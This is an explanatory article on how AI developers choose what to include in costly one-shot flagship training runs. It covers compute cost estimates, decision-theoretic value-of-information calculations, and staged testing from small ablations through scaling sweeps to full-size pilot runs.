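# Deciding what to scale when large AI training runs are scarce

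## Why a large training run gets only one attempt

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A developer makes one in a long computation called a training run. Before each new generation of models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors carry out many small training runs to find out which ideas work. They then carry out a very large one, the flagship run, which they can normally afford only once at full length. So they choose its design mostly on evidence from runs a small fraction of its size, and they learn how good the choice was after spending the money.

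### Pretraining, post-training and the units of compute

Training text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network's behavior depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers (around a trillion in the largest models) that begin at random values. At each step the computer passes a batch of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39 at that position, and one in two gives 0.69. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on fresh text.

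This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

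The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's internal state, from which the run can resume after a hardware fault. Each run also has a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a small gain in one pair of experiments may be luck.

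Developers measure the work in GPU-hours and FLOP. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips (graphics processing units) that do the arithmetic, usually Nvidia's H100. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that recent frontier training takes around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years.

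Our World in Data describes scaling as making a model bigger while training it on more data with more compute. Researchers have found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow together, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. A developer can train a series of small models, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a far larger model. Planning a flagship run depends on estimates like this.

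### What a developer fixes before launch

The recipe is everything the developer decides before a run: the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step), the mixture of data, and the schedule for changing some of these during training.

*No Second Run* (2026), a technical report by SII and Xinxu AI, gives an unusually full public account of a training recipe. It describes how a newly formed team trained a model called 801-30B from scratch. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, which routes each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The team's six data pipelines had more than 30 processing stages in total and turned raw web pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets. The training software went through more than 130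 versions and had 106 hyperparameter fields.

Developers cannot settle these choices one at a time, because they interact. A learning rate that suits one architecture may make another unstable. In the 801-30B project, training metrics showed that the load on the model's subnetworks had become uneven. The cause was a change in the infrastructure code that interacted with the optimizer's settings, and none of the data, infrastructure, training and evaluation teams had enough evidence to find it alone. Even ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 possible recipes, and a developer would have to train them all to be certain which was best.

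A team can still change some of the recipe after launch. It can lower the learning rate halfway through or edit the data mixture for the remaining tokens, and the 801-30B team kept records of both kinds of change. Architecture is much harder to change, since by the middle of a run the parameters have values that work only in the network they were trained in. A team also can't remove the effect of data the model has already trained on without going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the training from there.

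### What one flagship run costs

*No Second Run* compares pretraining with academic post-training research, where a trial may take 10 H100-hours and a project can run tens to hundreds of trials at full length. The 801-30B run used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over three months to train on 11.8 trillion tokens, and the team could do it only once. At 10 hours a trial, 200,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 20,000 post-training trials.

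The 801-30B run was small by the standards of the largest companies, although its makers call it frontier pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. That is at least hundreds of times the compute used for 801-30B. Half a million H100-hours cost about a million dollars at 2024 cloud prices, so a team with a modest budget cannot afford to repeat even a run of that size.

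Epoch AI based its cost estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which probably trained between May and September 2024, on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. These ranges give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the cost was probably a few hundred million dollars. Both this and the Grok 4 figure are outside estimates, and the Grok 4 figure depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model.

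These sums have grown quickly. Lambda, a cloud provider, suggested a cost of over $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. The reconstructions above fall well short of those forecasts. Epoch AI had calculated that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's database up to July 2026, finds that the most expensive run on record cost roughly ten times what GPT-4 did, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

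However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. The most expensive run of 2026 may therefore well have cost more than any in Poleg's chart.

Duration matters as much as price. According to Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. The Grok 4 estimate is consistent with that, since 246 million H100-hours would keep 100,000 of the chips busy for a little over 100 days. A second attempt would need the same machines for about another 100 days.

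### Where the rest of the compute goes

Published estimates suggest that these runs take up a small share of a developer's research budget. Using reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and so doubled it to $2 billion. It then estimated that the final runs for every model OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million. The other nine-tenths went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch did not include "derisking runs", the trial runs that precede a final run, in the $500 million.

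That estimate covered one company in one year, and its denominator included a guess. Two Chinese developers have since gone public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) used those disclosures to repeat the analysis for Epoch in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
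|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12% as well. With three companies and wide error bars, the safe conclusion is only that final runs are the smaller part of spending at every company studied.

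The shares also measure dollars, not calculations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long steady run because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. If experiments did half as many calculations per GPU-hour, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would correspond to about 17% of the calculations, which is still a minority.

The figures for 2026 are larger but less informative. Anthropic's IPO filing shows $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it, so the share spent on final runs is unknown. Its total has kept climbing, with nearly $10 billion in the third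 quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Time seems to limit the number of large training runs more than money does. Final runs take only a tenth of the budget, and OpenAI could have found a few hundred million dollars for a second GPT-4.5 run in 2024. But that run would have tied up tens of thousands of chips for another three to five months, delaying experiments for the next model while competitors released theirs. Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, suggests that OpenAI passed up a larger effort because of the extra time and compute it would have needed under strong market pressure. That is an outsider's reading of the company's motives, though it is consistent with these figures. The small team behind 801-30B simply could not get enough compute for a second full-length run.

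### Large reinforcement-learning runs

Post-training long took little compute, and at 10 H100-hours a trial it still does for academic groups. That is no longer true at the scale of a flagship model, because RL uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining. In RL, the model has to generate its attempts token by token before the optimizer can learn from them, and generation leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For RL they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, a discrepancy they don't explain. If we compare the midpoints of the ranges on a log scale, the same number of calculations takes about twice as many GPU-hours in RL as in pretraining with the main-text range, and about seven times as many with the appendix range.

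Developers also have reason to make RL runs bigger. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to resume increasing its training compute once it had learned to scale post-training productively. An RL run that approaches pretraining in size competes for the same cluster, and it can start only when a base model is ready, which puts it close to the release date. The developer then has little time or compute to repeat it. This is an inference from cost and timing, since companies publish very little about how many large RL runs they carry out. The evidence that large runs are scarce is stronger for pretraining.

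### The decision

A developer preparing a flagship run has a long list of candidate changes, such as a new optimizer, a different way of filtering web text, or an architecture that looked good in a paper. It can try many of them in proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs used to predict how a choice will turn out in a large one. The flagship run combines the selected changes and produces one result for all of them together, so the developer must choose them using evidence from a smaller scale.

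The choice of what to scale can go wrong in two ways. A change that helped small models may hurt the large one, though the damage will at least show up somewhere in the metrics. Or the developer may leave out a change that would have helped, and nobody will find out because nobody trains a large model with that change.

The 801-30B team is skeptical about how much small runs can settle. Small differences between fitted curves grow large by the time training reaches trillions of tokens. In *No Second Run*, the team argues that when a question involves architecture, infrastructure and data together, a proxy study thorough enough to answer it costs as much as the run it was supposed to protect. The team used its own two shortened pilot runs to find faults and did not try to extrapolate scores from them. Developers also want pretraining to leave post-training headroom, meaning how much the base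 model can still gain from later fine-tuning and RL, which is hard to measure at any scale because no single score during pretraining measures it.

The tests also take compute. An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a recipe and holds the rest fixed, took the 801-30B team GPU-weeks whenever it had to isolate a single cause, and the team never tested most of its hypotheses end to end. A developer therefore has to ration its experiments too, and ask of each one whether any possible result would change what goes into the launch.

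## Working out what a test is worth before a costly run

A developer deciding which experiments to run has to compare what each test would cost with what its result could save. Statisticians and economists worked out how to do this decades before the first large language models. Suppose a developer is considering one change to a recipe it already trusts. If the change works, it improves the flagship run by an amount worth G dollars, and if it harms the run, the developer loses L dollars. Leaving the change out gains and loses nothing.

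### Adopting a change without a test

Let p be the probability that the change works. The expected value of adopting it is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(G + L). That threshold is one half if the possible gain and loss are equal, two thirds if the loss is twice the gain, and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain. The same threshold applies whether an experienced engineer or an AI agent estimates p.

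In a flagship run, the loss can easily be much larger than the gain. A change that cuts the compute needed by 5% saves $25 million on a $500 million run. If the change could ruin the whole run, L might be as high as $500 million, and the threshold would be 500/525, or about 95%. Without a test, a careful developer should leave out even a change with a 90% chance of working, and will end up with a conservative recipe.

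### A worked example with imaginary figures

Suppose G is $100 million, L is $150 million and p is 0.7. The threshold is 150/250, or 0.6, so adopting the change untested is better than leaving it out. The average gain is 0.7 × $100 million − 0.3 × $150 million = $25 million.

If the developer could find out for certain whether the change works, it would adopt the change in 70% of cases and leave it out in the rest. That would be worth $70 million on average, $45 million more than deciding without knowing. This $45 million is the expected value of perfect information, and no test of the change can be worth more.

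Real tests reject some good changes and pass some harmful ones. Suppose the developer can pay $10 million for a pilot run, which trains the whole intended recipe at or near full model size and stops early on purpose. The pilot passes 90% of changes that would work and 20% of changes that would do harm, and the developer adopts only what passes. The chance that the change is good and passes is 63%, which adds $63 million to the expected value. The chance that it is harmful and passes anyway is 6%, which subtracts $9 million. The expected value is therefore $54 million, or $29 million more than adopting the change untested. After paying for the pilot, the developer is $19 million ahead.

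A longer pilot costs $30 million and is more accurate, passing 97% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. The expected value rises to about $65.7 million, but the higher cost offsets most of the improvement.

| Choice | Cost of the test | Expected value before that cost | Expected value after it | Gain over adopting untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the change out | none | $0 | $0 | −$25 million |
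| Adopt it untested | none | $25 million | $25 million | none |
| $10 million pilot | $10 million | $54 million | $44 million | $19 million |
| $30 million pilot | $30 million | $65.7 million | $35.7 million | $10.7 million |

The terms for these quantities come from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The $29 million is the expected value of sample information, and the $19 million left after paying for the test is the expected net gain of sampling. Raiffa and Schlaifer also pointed out that a result is worth nothing if it leaves the original choice unchanged. Ronald Howard developed the idea further in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

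The $10 million pilot is valuable here because its result determines whether the developer should adopt the change. A pass raises the probability that the change works from 70% to 91%, and a failure lowers it to 23%, well below the 60% threshold for adopting it. A developer that started out 95% sure would still be about 70% sure after a failed pilot, so it would adopt the change either way and waste the $10 million. One that started at 20% would reach only 53% after a pass, so it would leave the change out either way. With these error rates and stakes, the pilot is worth its cost only if the developer starts with a probability between about 33% and 85%.

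The right size of test also depends on the stakes. If G and L were both twice as large, the net value of the $30 million pilot would be about $3 million higher than that of the $10 million one. A developer whose flagship runs keep growing should therefore expect to spend more on pilots, at least for changes that could do serious harm.

### When to stop testing

Raiffa and Schlaifer gave a limit on further testing. After any test, some expected loss remains because the developer may still make the wrong choice, and it never pays to increase spending on tests by more than that loss. In the example, the expected value is $70 million with perfect information and $54 million with the cheaper pilot, so the remaining loss is $16 million. The longer pilot costs $20 million more than the cheaper one, so the developer can rule it out without estimating its error rates.

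A developer can decide after each test result whether to test again. *Meeting 12*, a set of lecture notes from Linköping University in Sweden, describes this approach, called sequential testing. Suppose the $10 million pilot has passed the change. The remaining chance of harm is about 9%, so even a test that removed all doubt would be worth only $13 million. A second $10 million pilot with the same error rates would be worth about $1.3 million, even if its mistakes were independent of the first pilot's, so the developer should stop testing and adopt the change.

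If the change fails the pilot, there is more left to learn. It still has a 23% chance of being worth $100 million, so certainty would be worth about $23 million. Repeating the same pilot would not help, because a pass would raise the probability only to 57%, still below the threshold. Another test would make sense only if it were more accurate than the first and still cheap. With only the two pilots in this example to choose from, the developer should drop the change.

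### What the example leaves out

The example counts only the price of the pilot. If the developer has to hold up its flagship run to wait for the result, the delay may cost more than the pilot. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what a month's delay costs an AI developer, but at the cluster sizes and prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, the chips alone would cost about $10 million to $50 million a week. At the low end of that range, two idle weeks would cost $20 million, which is more than the pilot's $19 million net gain.

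If testing delays the flagship run, a developer can use the chips for its many other experiments, so it loses the difference in value between the flagship run and that work. It may also lose ground to rivals, because a model that would lead the field in March may be ordinary by June. A developer can avoid much of this loss by running its pilots while it is still preparing the data and software for the launch.

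Other omissions make testing look less valuable than it is. Several changes can share a pilot, which divides the cost among them and may reveal harmful interactions that separate tests would miss. However, a shared pilot gives one result for the whole set. If five independent changes each have a 70% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 17%, so the pilot will probably show a problem, and the developer will need more tests to find which change caused it.

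The results of one test may also help with later runs. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to pick pretraining data using small models, used about 820,000 H100-hours on its pretraining experiments. At 2024 cloud prices that is about $1.6 million, comparable to or more than the cost of the 801-30B team's whole flagship run. No single run of that size could justify the expense, but results that guide many later runs might. In the worked example, the longer, $30 million pilot comes out about $8.4 million behind the $10 million one, but it would become the better choice if its extra knowledge were worth more than that to the next generation of models.

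The option to stop midway, by contrast, makes testing less necessary. The $150 million loss assumes that the developer discovers the harm too late to limit it much. If the harm showed up early, the developer could stop, return to its trusted recipe and lose only $60 million. The threshold would then fall to 60/160, or 37.5%. Adopting the change untested would be worth $52 million, and the $10 million pilot would raise that by only $7.4 million, less than it costs. Closely monitoring the big run can therefore replace some of the tests before it, but only for faults that show up early.

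### The option to wait

A developer can also postpone the decision. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) argued that when a company cannot undo an investment and the future is uncertain, the chance to wait for better information has a value of its own, even though the information will never be complete. In Pindyck's phrase, a company that invests is "killing" its option to invest later, and it should count the loss of that option as part of the cost.

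*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) simulates an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably. For reasonable parameter values, it finds that a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A company that followed the usual rule and invested as soon as benefits exceeded costs would start much too early.

The factor of two is specific to their model and isn't a rule for training runs, but the principle carries over. Suppose other researchers are about to publish results that will settle whether the change in the worked example works. Like any other perfect test, those results are worth up to $45 million, so the developer should wait for them only if the delay costs less than that. A developer racing several rivals may therefore be right to launch before a question is settled, even if a monopolist would wait for the answer.

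There seems to be little published work that applies this kind of analysis to the launch of a training run. Recent papers apply it to neighbouring decisions:

- *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, pay for a small pilot, or wait. As uncertainty about future AI progress increases, piloting and waiting both become more valuable, while the value of deploying stays the same. A pilot has little option value if what the company learns applies only to one model or to a temporary interface.
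- *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) recommends against a pilot when its information is worth less than its cost, unless the company states some other reason for it. It assigns no information value on benefits to a trial that can reveal errors but not gains, though such a trial may still be worth funding to learn about risk.
- *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) sets the size of a pilot study by minimizing the sum of the pilot's cost and the expected cost of deploying the wrong version to users.

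The same reasoning applies to training runs with little modification. We can see the effect of uncertainty by changing the imaginary figures. If G were $200 million and L about $383 million, adopting the change untested would still be worth $25 million on average, but perfect information would be worth $115 million instead of $45 million, because the bad outcome to avoid is much worse. The distinction between errors and gains matters too. The 801-30B team used its pilot runs to find faults, so it could learn a lot about L from them and very little about G.

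### Waiting for cheaper compute

Even a developer with no open questions about its recipe might gain by delaying a run, because chips and algorithms keep improving. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out when a delay is worthwhile. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and deadline that buys its chips on the day the run starts. The developer's total compute is proportional to the computing speed each dollar buys on that day times the time left until the deadline. Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second.

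If the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the product of that amount and the time left is largest when 1/g years remain. The developer should therefore wait until then to start, or start immediately if less time remains. Sevilla and colleagues put the growth from better hardware at 0.281 a year, which gives a best run length of about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms shortened this to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well shortened it to 6.5 months. In a May 2026 update, they calculated that the last figure would be 10.2 months if the developer could keep adding new chips during the run.

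Epoch AI has since revised the inputs. It now estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. Together, these give a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If this trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

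Under the model, a developer planning a run of about 100 days with a fixed deadline does better to start immediately. Delaying the start by 30 days would give the developer about 12% more effective compute per day, using Epoch AI's current rates, but would cut the run to 70 days, reducing total effective compute by about 21%. Waiting is better only when the deadline is more than about 8.6 months away.

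If the release date can move with the start, the developer can wait a month and still do a full 100-day run, with 12% more effective compute. Whether that justifies releasing the model a month later depends on the competition. The 12% is optimistic for a developer that already owns its chips, since those chips do not improve. Algorithms alone account for about 9.6% a month, and the developer gets that gain only if it learns of the new methods and can trust them in its big run. For a developer renting a small part of a cloud provider's capacity, Sevilla and colleagues noted that it should wait as long as possible, then train briefly on many more chips.

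*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that two of the model's assumptions are false. It found that past run lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose run lengths. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch defended the model's argument as an upper bound while agreeing that developers also consider other things. That seems the right way to use the model. A developer can use it to see that a two-year run would be a mistake, but not to decide whether to launch this month or next.

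### How uncertain G, L and the probability are

Everything above assumes that the developer knows G, L and p. In practice it has to estimate all three, and small errors can change the decision. If the developer in the worked example knows G and L only to within a factor of two, L could be anywhere from 0.375 to 6 times G. The threshold could then be anywhere from 27% to 86%, so an estimate of 70% could fall on either side of it.

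G is hard to price because a lower loss has no market value. One approach is to estimate how much extra compute the developer would need to get the same improvement without the change, but this misses effects on post-training and on the cost of running the finished model. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* (Emadi, 2026) points out that studies often measure cost in FLOP, while a team spends money and time waiting, and that a system's lifetime cost includes the cost of every query it answers. A change that makes each answer cheaper might be worth ten times as much in a popular product as in an unpopular one, and the developer has to decide before it knows how popular the product will be.

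Raiffa and Schlaifer observed that a decision-maker often finds it easier to estimate the difference between two choices than the total profit from either. An AI developer only needs to know how much better or worse one change would make its flagship model, not what the model will earn. For consequences without a price, they suggested asking how much cash the decision-maker would pay to avoid them. A developer could use this to put a figure on the embarrassment of a late release, though people in the company would probably give very different answers.

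Estimates of G also tend to be too high when the developer picked the change from many candidates. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the same problem in bidding for oil leases, in an article that Howard and Matheson reprinted. The company that wins a lease is usually the one that most overestimated its value. In one of their examples, ten tracts were worth $100 million in total. A single bidder's estimates also totaled $100 million, but with 16 bidders, the highest estimates for each tract totaled $325 million. In a simpler example, six bidders make unbiased estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the true value, and the highest estimate averages 1.71 times the true value.

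A developer that tries dozens of changes and keeps the one with the biggest measured gain has probably overestimated that gain, as winning bidders often overestimate the value of what they win. If the true G in the worked example were $60 million instead of $100 million, the threshold would rise to 71%, and adopting the change untested would lose $3 million on average. The more candidates the developer has compared, and the noisier its small runs, the more it should reduce its estimate of G before doing this calculation.

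The probability p depends on how well small experiments predict large runs, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters. With 16 or fewer settings tried at each size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. Even after a thorough search, their extrapolations of the loss to larger models compounded small errors. A developer that has tuned its small models badly may therefore be much too confident about a change. A company that keeps good records could check its estimates against how often similar changes helped in earlier flagship runs, but it has had only a few such runs to learn from.

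A change can help or hurt by any amount. Raiffa and Schlaifer showed that when the value of a change is proportional to its effect, only the average expected effect matters for deciding whether to adopt it. The spread of possible effects matters for deciding whether to test it first. Suppose a change to a $500 million run might save anywhere from −10% to 20% of the compute, with all values equally likely. The average saving is 5%, so without a test the developer should adopt the change. A test that revealed the exact saving would be worth about $8.3 million. If the range were −2% to 12%, the average would still be 5%, but the same test would be worth only about $700,000.

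Rough estimates can settle some cases. If perfect information about a change might be worth anywhere from $1 million to $10 million, a $50,000 ablation is clearly worth running, provided its result could change the recipe. A $20 million pilot of the same change would cost more than it could be worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where the decision-maker expects it to be worth the effort, and they left the initial list of options to intuition.

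## Testing changes in stages, from small ablations to pilot runs

A $10 million pilot can be worth the money for one important change, but a developer with a hundred candidate changes can't pilot them all. The developer first tests them at almost no cost, drops the failures, and spends more on testing the rest. This series of increasingly large and expensive tests is called a de-risking ladder.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the company tested changes in stages while preparing SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The playbook's rule is to change nothing in a working recipe without testing that the change helps. A change passes if it improves the capabilities the developer cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as faster answers or lower memory use, and does no more harm than the developer has decided to accept.

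The working recipe, or baseline, usually comes from an earlier model. Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI started Kimi K2 from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Other people have already found most of the faults in such a baseline, so the developer mainly has to test its own changes.

### Unit tests and toy runs

The tests that need the least compute check software. A unit test runs a piece of code on an input with a known answer and checks that the code returns it. The 801-30B team found a bug that changed the order of the training data when a run resumed on a different number of parallel workers. A developer could catch this by stopping a tiny run, resuming it with more workers and checking whether the next few batches match the original order. Hugging Face recommends testing every code change, including routine library upgrades. It also recommends checking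 that the evaluation software reproduces the published scores of known models, because the team will use it to judge every later test.

A toy run checks whether a new mechanism can do its job at all. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a new form of attention, the part of a network that looks back at earlier text. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) needs less compute because it keeps a memory of fixed size and learns what to forget. The team first trained two-layer networks on three artificial tasks, which were repeating a random string backwards, recalling values paired with keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. KDA was the most accurate at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba2, an established alternative, failed all three tasks. Toy runs can rule out a mechanism with very little compute,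 but passing them shows only that it can remember, which is still far from showing that it makes a better language model.

### Single-change ablations on small models

Hugging Face ran most of its architecture tests on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time and keeping the total number of parameters about equal. Each run took eight H100s about a day and a half, or about 300 GPU-hours. That is about a thousandth of the 276,480 GPU-hours in SmolLM3's main run. Each ablation in *Kimi Linear* (2025) used a similar share, about 0.15% of the final run's compute, if we approximate compute as training tokens times active parameters (those that a token passes through).

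Ablations can still use a lot of compute in total. Hugging Face ran more than 100 before and during SmolLM3's main run, using 115,200 GPU-hours, 42% as much as the main run.

Loss is a good guide to many architectural choices but a poor guide to data choices, because a model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on web pages without being more capable. Hugging Face therefore also scored its ablations on benchmarks, mostly using 1,000 questions from each to save time. A score of 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain on a single benchmark is weak evidence of improvement.

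The *Kimi Linear* ablations show both ways of passing. The team compared ratios of KDA layers to standard attention layers using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Three KDA layers for each standard one gave a perplexity of 5.65 on held-out text, against 5.77 for standard attention alone. A ratio of one to one gave 5.66, too small a difference from 5.65 to judge from single runs, but it would have made the finished model slower, so the team chose three to one.

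Hugging Face has found that developers can confidently drop a change that hurts small models, but that a change that helps them needs a longer test. Attention Residuals, a new way of carrying information between layers, may be an exception to the first rule. Moonshot adopted it in Kimi K3, its 2026 flagship, but *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) found it worse than the baseline in models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter test was short, at about 1.3 billion tokens if the stated batch size covers all eight chips. Perhaps the method helps only in longer runs or alongside K3's other changes, or perhaps Moonshot made a mistake. The public evidence doesn't settle it, though other changes have also hurt small models and helped large ones, or the reverse.

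### Scaling sweeps

In a scaling sweep, researchers train the baseline and the changed recipe at several sizes to see whether the advantage grows, holds or shrinks. The sweep in *Kimi Linear* covered five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, on 38.8 billion to 128 billion tokens. By the same approximation as before, it used about 3% of the final run's compute for each architecture. The team carefully tuned the baseline's hyperparameters and reused them for the new design, which slightly favored the baseline.

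The fitted losses were 2.3092 × C^−0.0536 for standard attention and 2.2879 × C^−0.0527 for Kimi Linear, where C is compute in PFLOP/s-days (one is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP). The team reported that standard attention needed 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But its loss falls slightly faster with compute, so Kimi Linear's advantage shrinks with scale. If we extend both formulas to the final run's compute, the advantage is only about 5%. The curves cross at roughly 30,000 PFLOP/s-days, about 2,000 times the compute of the sweep's largest run.

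That crossing point is very uncertain. Rounding in the fourth decimal place of the exponents could alone put it anywhere from about 10,000 to 100,000, and the statistical error in the fits is probably larger than the rounding error. The sweep is decent evidence that the change helps over a roughly ninefold range of compute, but weak evidence about its effect on a flagship run.

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which introduces an architecture that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, notes that many ideas work at one small size and then fail at larger ones. It compares four ordinary models of increasing size with four looped models that use matching compute. Each model trained on 1,000 tokens per active parameter, long enough for benchmark scores to settle, and the looped models' advantage did not vanish as size increased. Hugging Face's small ablations used 45 tokens per parameter,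 and the SmolLM3 main run used about 3,700. A short ablation may therefore mostly measure how quickly a model learns at the start.

A developer can also use a sweep to forecast how a finished recipe will perform at a larger size. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) does this for OLMo 2, a family of open models. It uses four models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and data mixture. Because such a sweep varies only size and training length, it can't show whether a different recipe would be better.

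### Why changes that pass alone can fail together

Suppose twenty changes have passed every test, and each is 98% likely to be harmless in the flagship run. If these chances are independent, all twenty are harmless with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one launch in three would include at least one harmful change. To be 95% sure that all twenty are harmless, the developer would need to be about 99.7% sure of each one.

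The changes can also interfere with each other. Twenty changes make 190 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful interaction, there would be a 17% chance of at least one, and the chance of a clean launch would drop to about 55%. Single-change ablations can't find these faults because they never test two changes together.

Interactions can also make a change look worse than it is. Moonshot's report on *Kimi K2* describes Muon, an optimizer that helps a model learn more from each token but can make training unstable. The team kept Muon and controlled the instability with a second technique, QK-Clip. A team that tested Muon alone might have rejected it.

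Hugging Face adds each successful change to the baseline before testing the next one, so every new change is tested together with all the accepted ones. This can still miss an early change that stops helping once later ones are added. A team with enough compute can find such changes with a leave-one-out analysis, which removes each change in turn from the full combination. Twenty changes would take 21 runs, including one with all of them. As 300-GPU-hour ablations, these runs would use about 2% of the compute of SmolLM3's main run. As full-size test runs of 604 billion tokens each, the length the 801-30B team used to compare optimizers, they would use more tokens than that team's entire main run. So a developer has to look for most interactions in small models and hope that the interactions in large models also appear there.

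### Combined recipes and full-size pilots

The next tests combine the accepted changes and move closer to the final size, using either a short run of the full model or a smaller proxy. Hugging Face trained the full 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens, about 1% of the final length. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so the company ran some ablations on a proxy with 3 billion parameters, half a billion of them active. A short run at full size can expose memory problems and size-dependent instabilities that a proxy may not show, though the proxy can be trained for longer.

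*Kimi Linear* took the first approach much further. The team trained four 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each: its own design, a version of it that encodes word order differently, standard attention, and a competing hybrid. Together, the four runs used almost as many tokens as the 5.7-trillion-token run that produced the released model.

The team's design beat both rival architectures on most benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 51.0, against 47.2 for standard attention and 47.9 for the rival hybrid. It lost to the hybrid on EvalPlus, a coding test, by 60.2 to 63.1. The team also put its design through the same post-training as standard attention and compared all four models on long documents. The rival hybrid had been ahead of standard attention after pretraining but fell behind it in this comparison, which a team choosing designs on pretraining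 scores alone would have missed.

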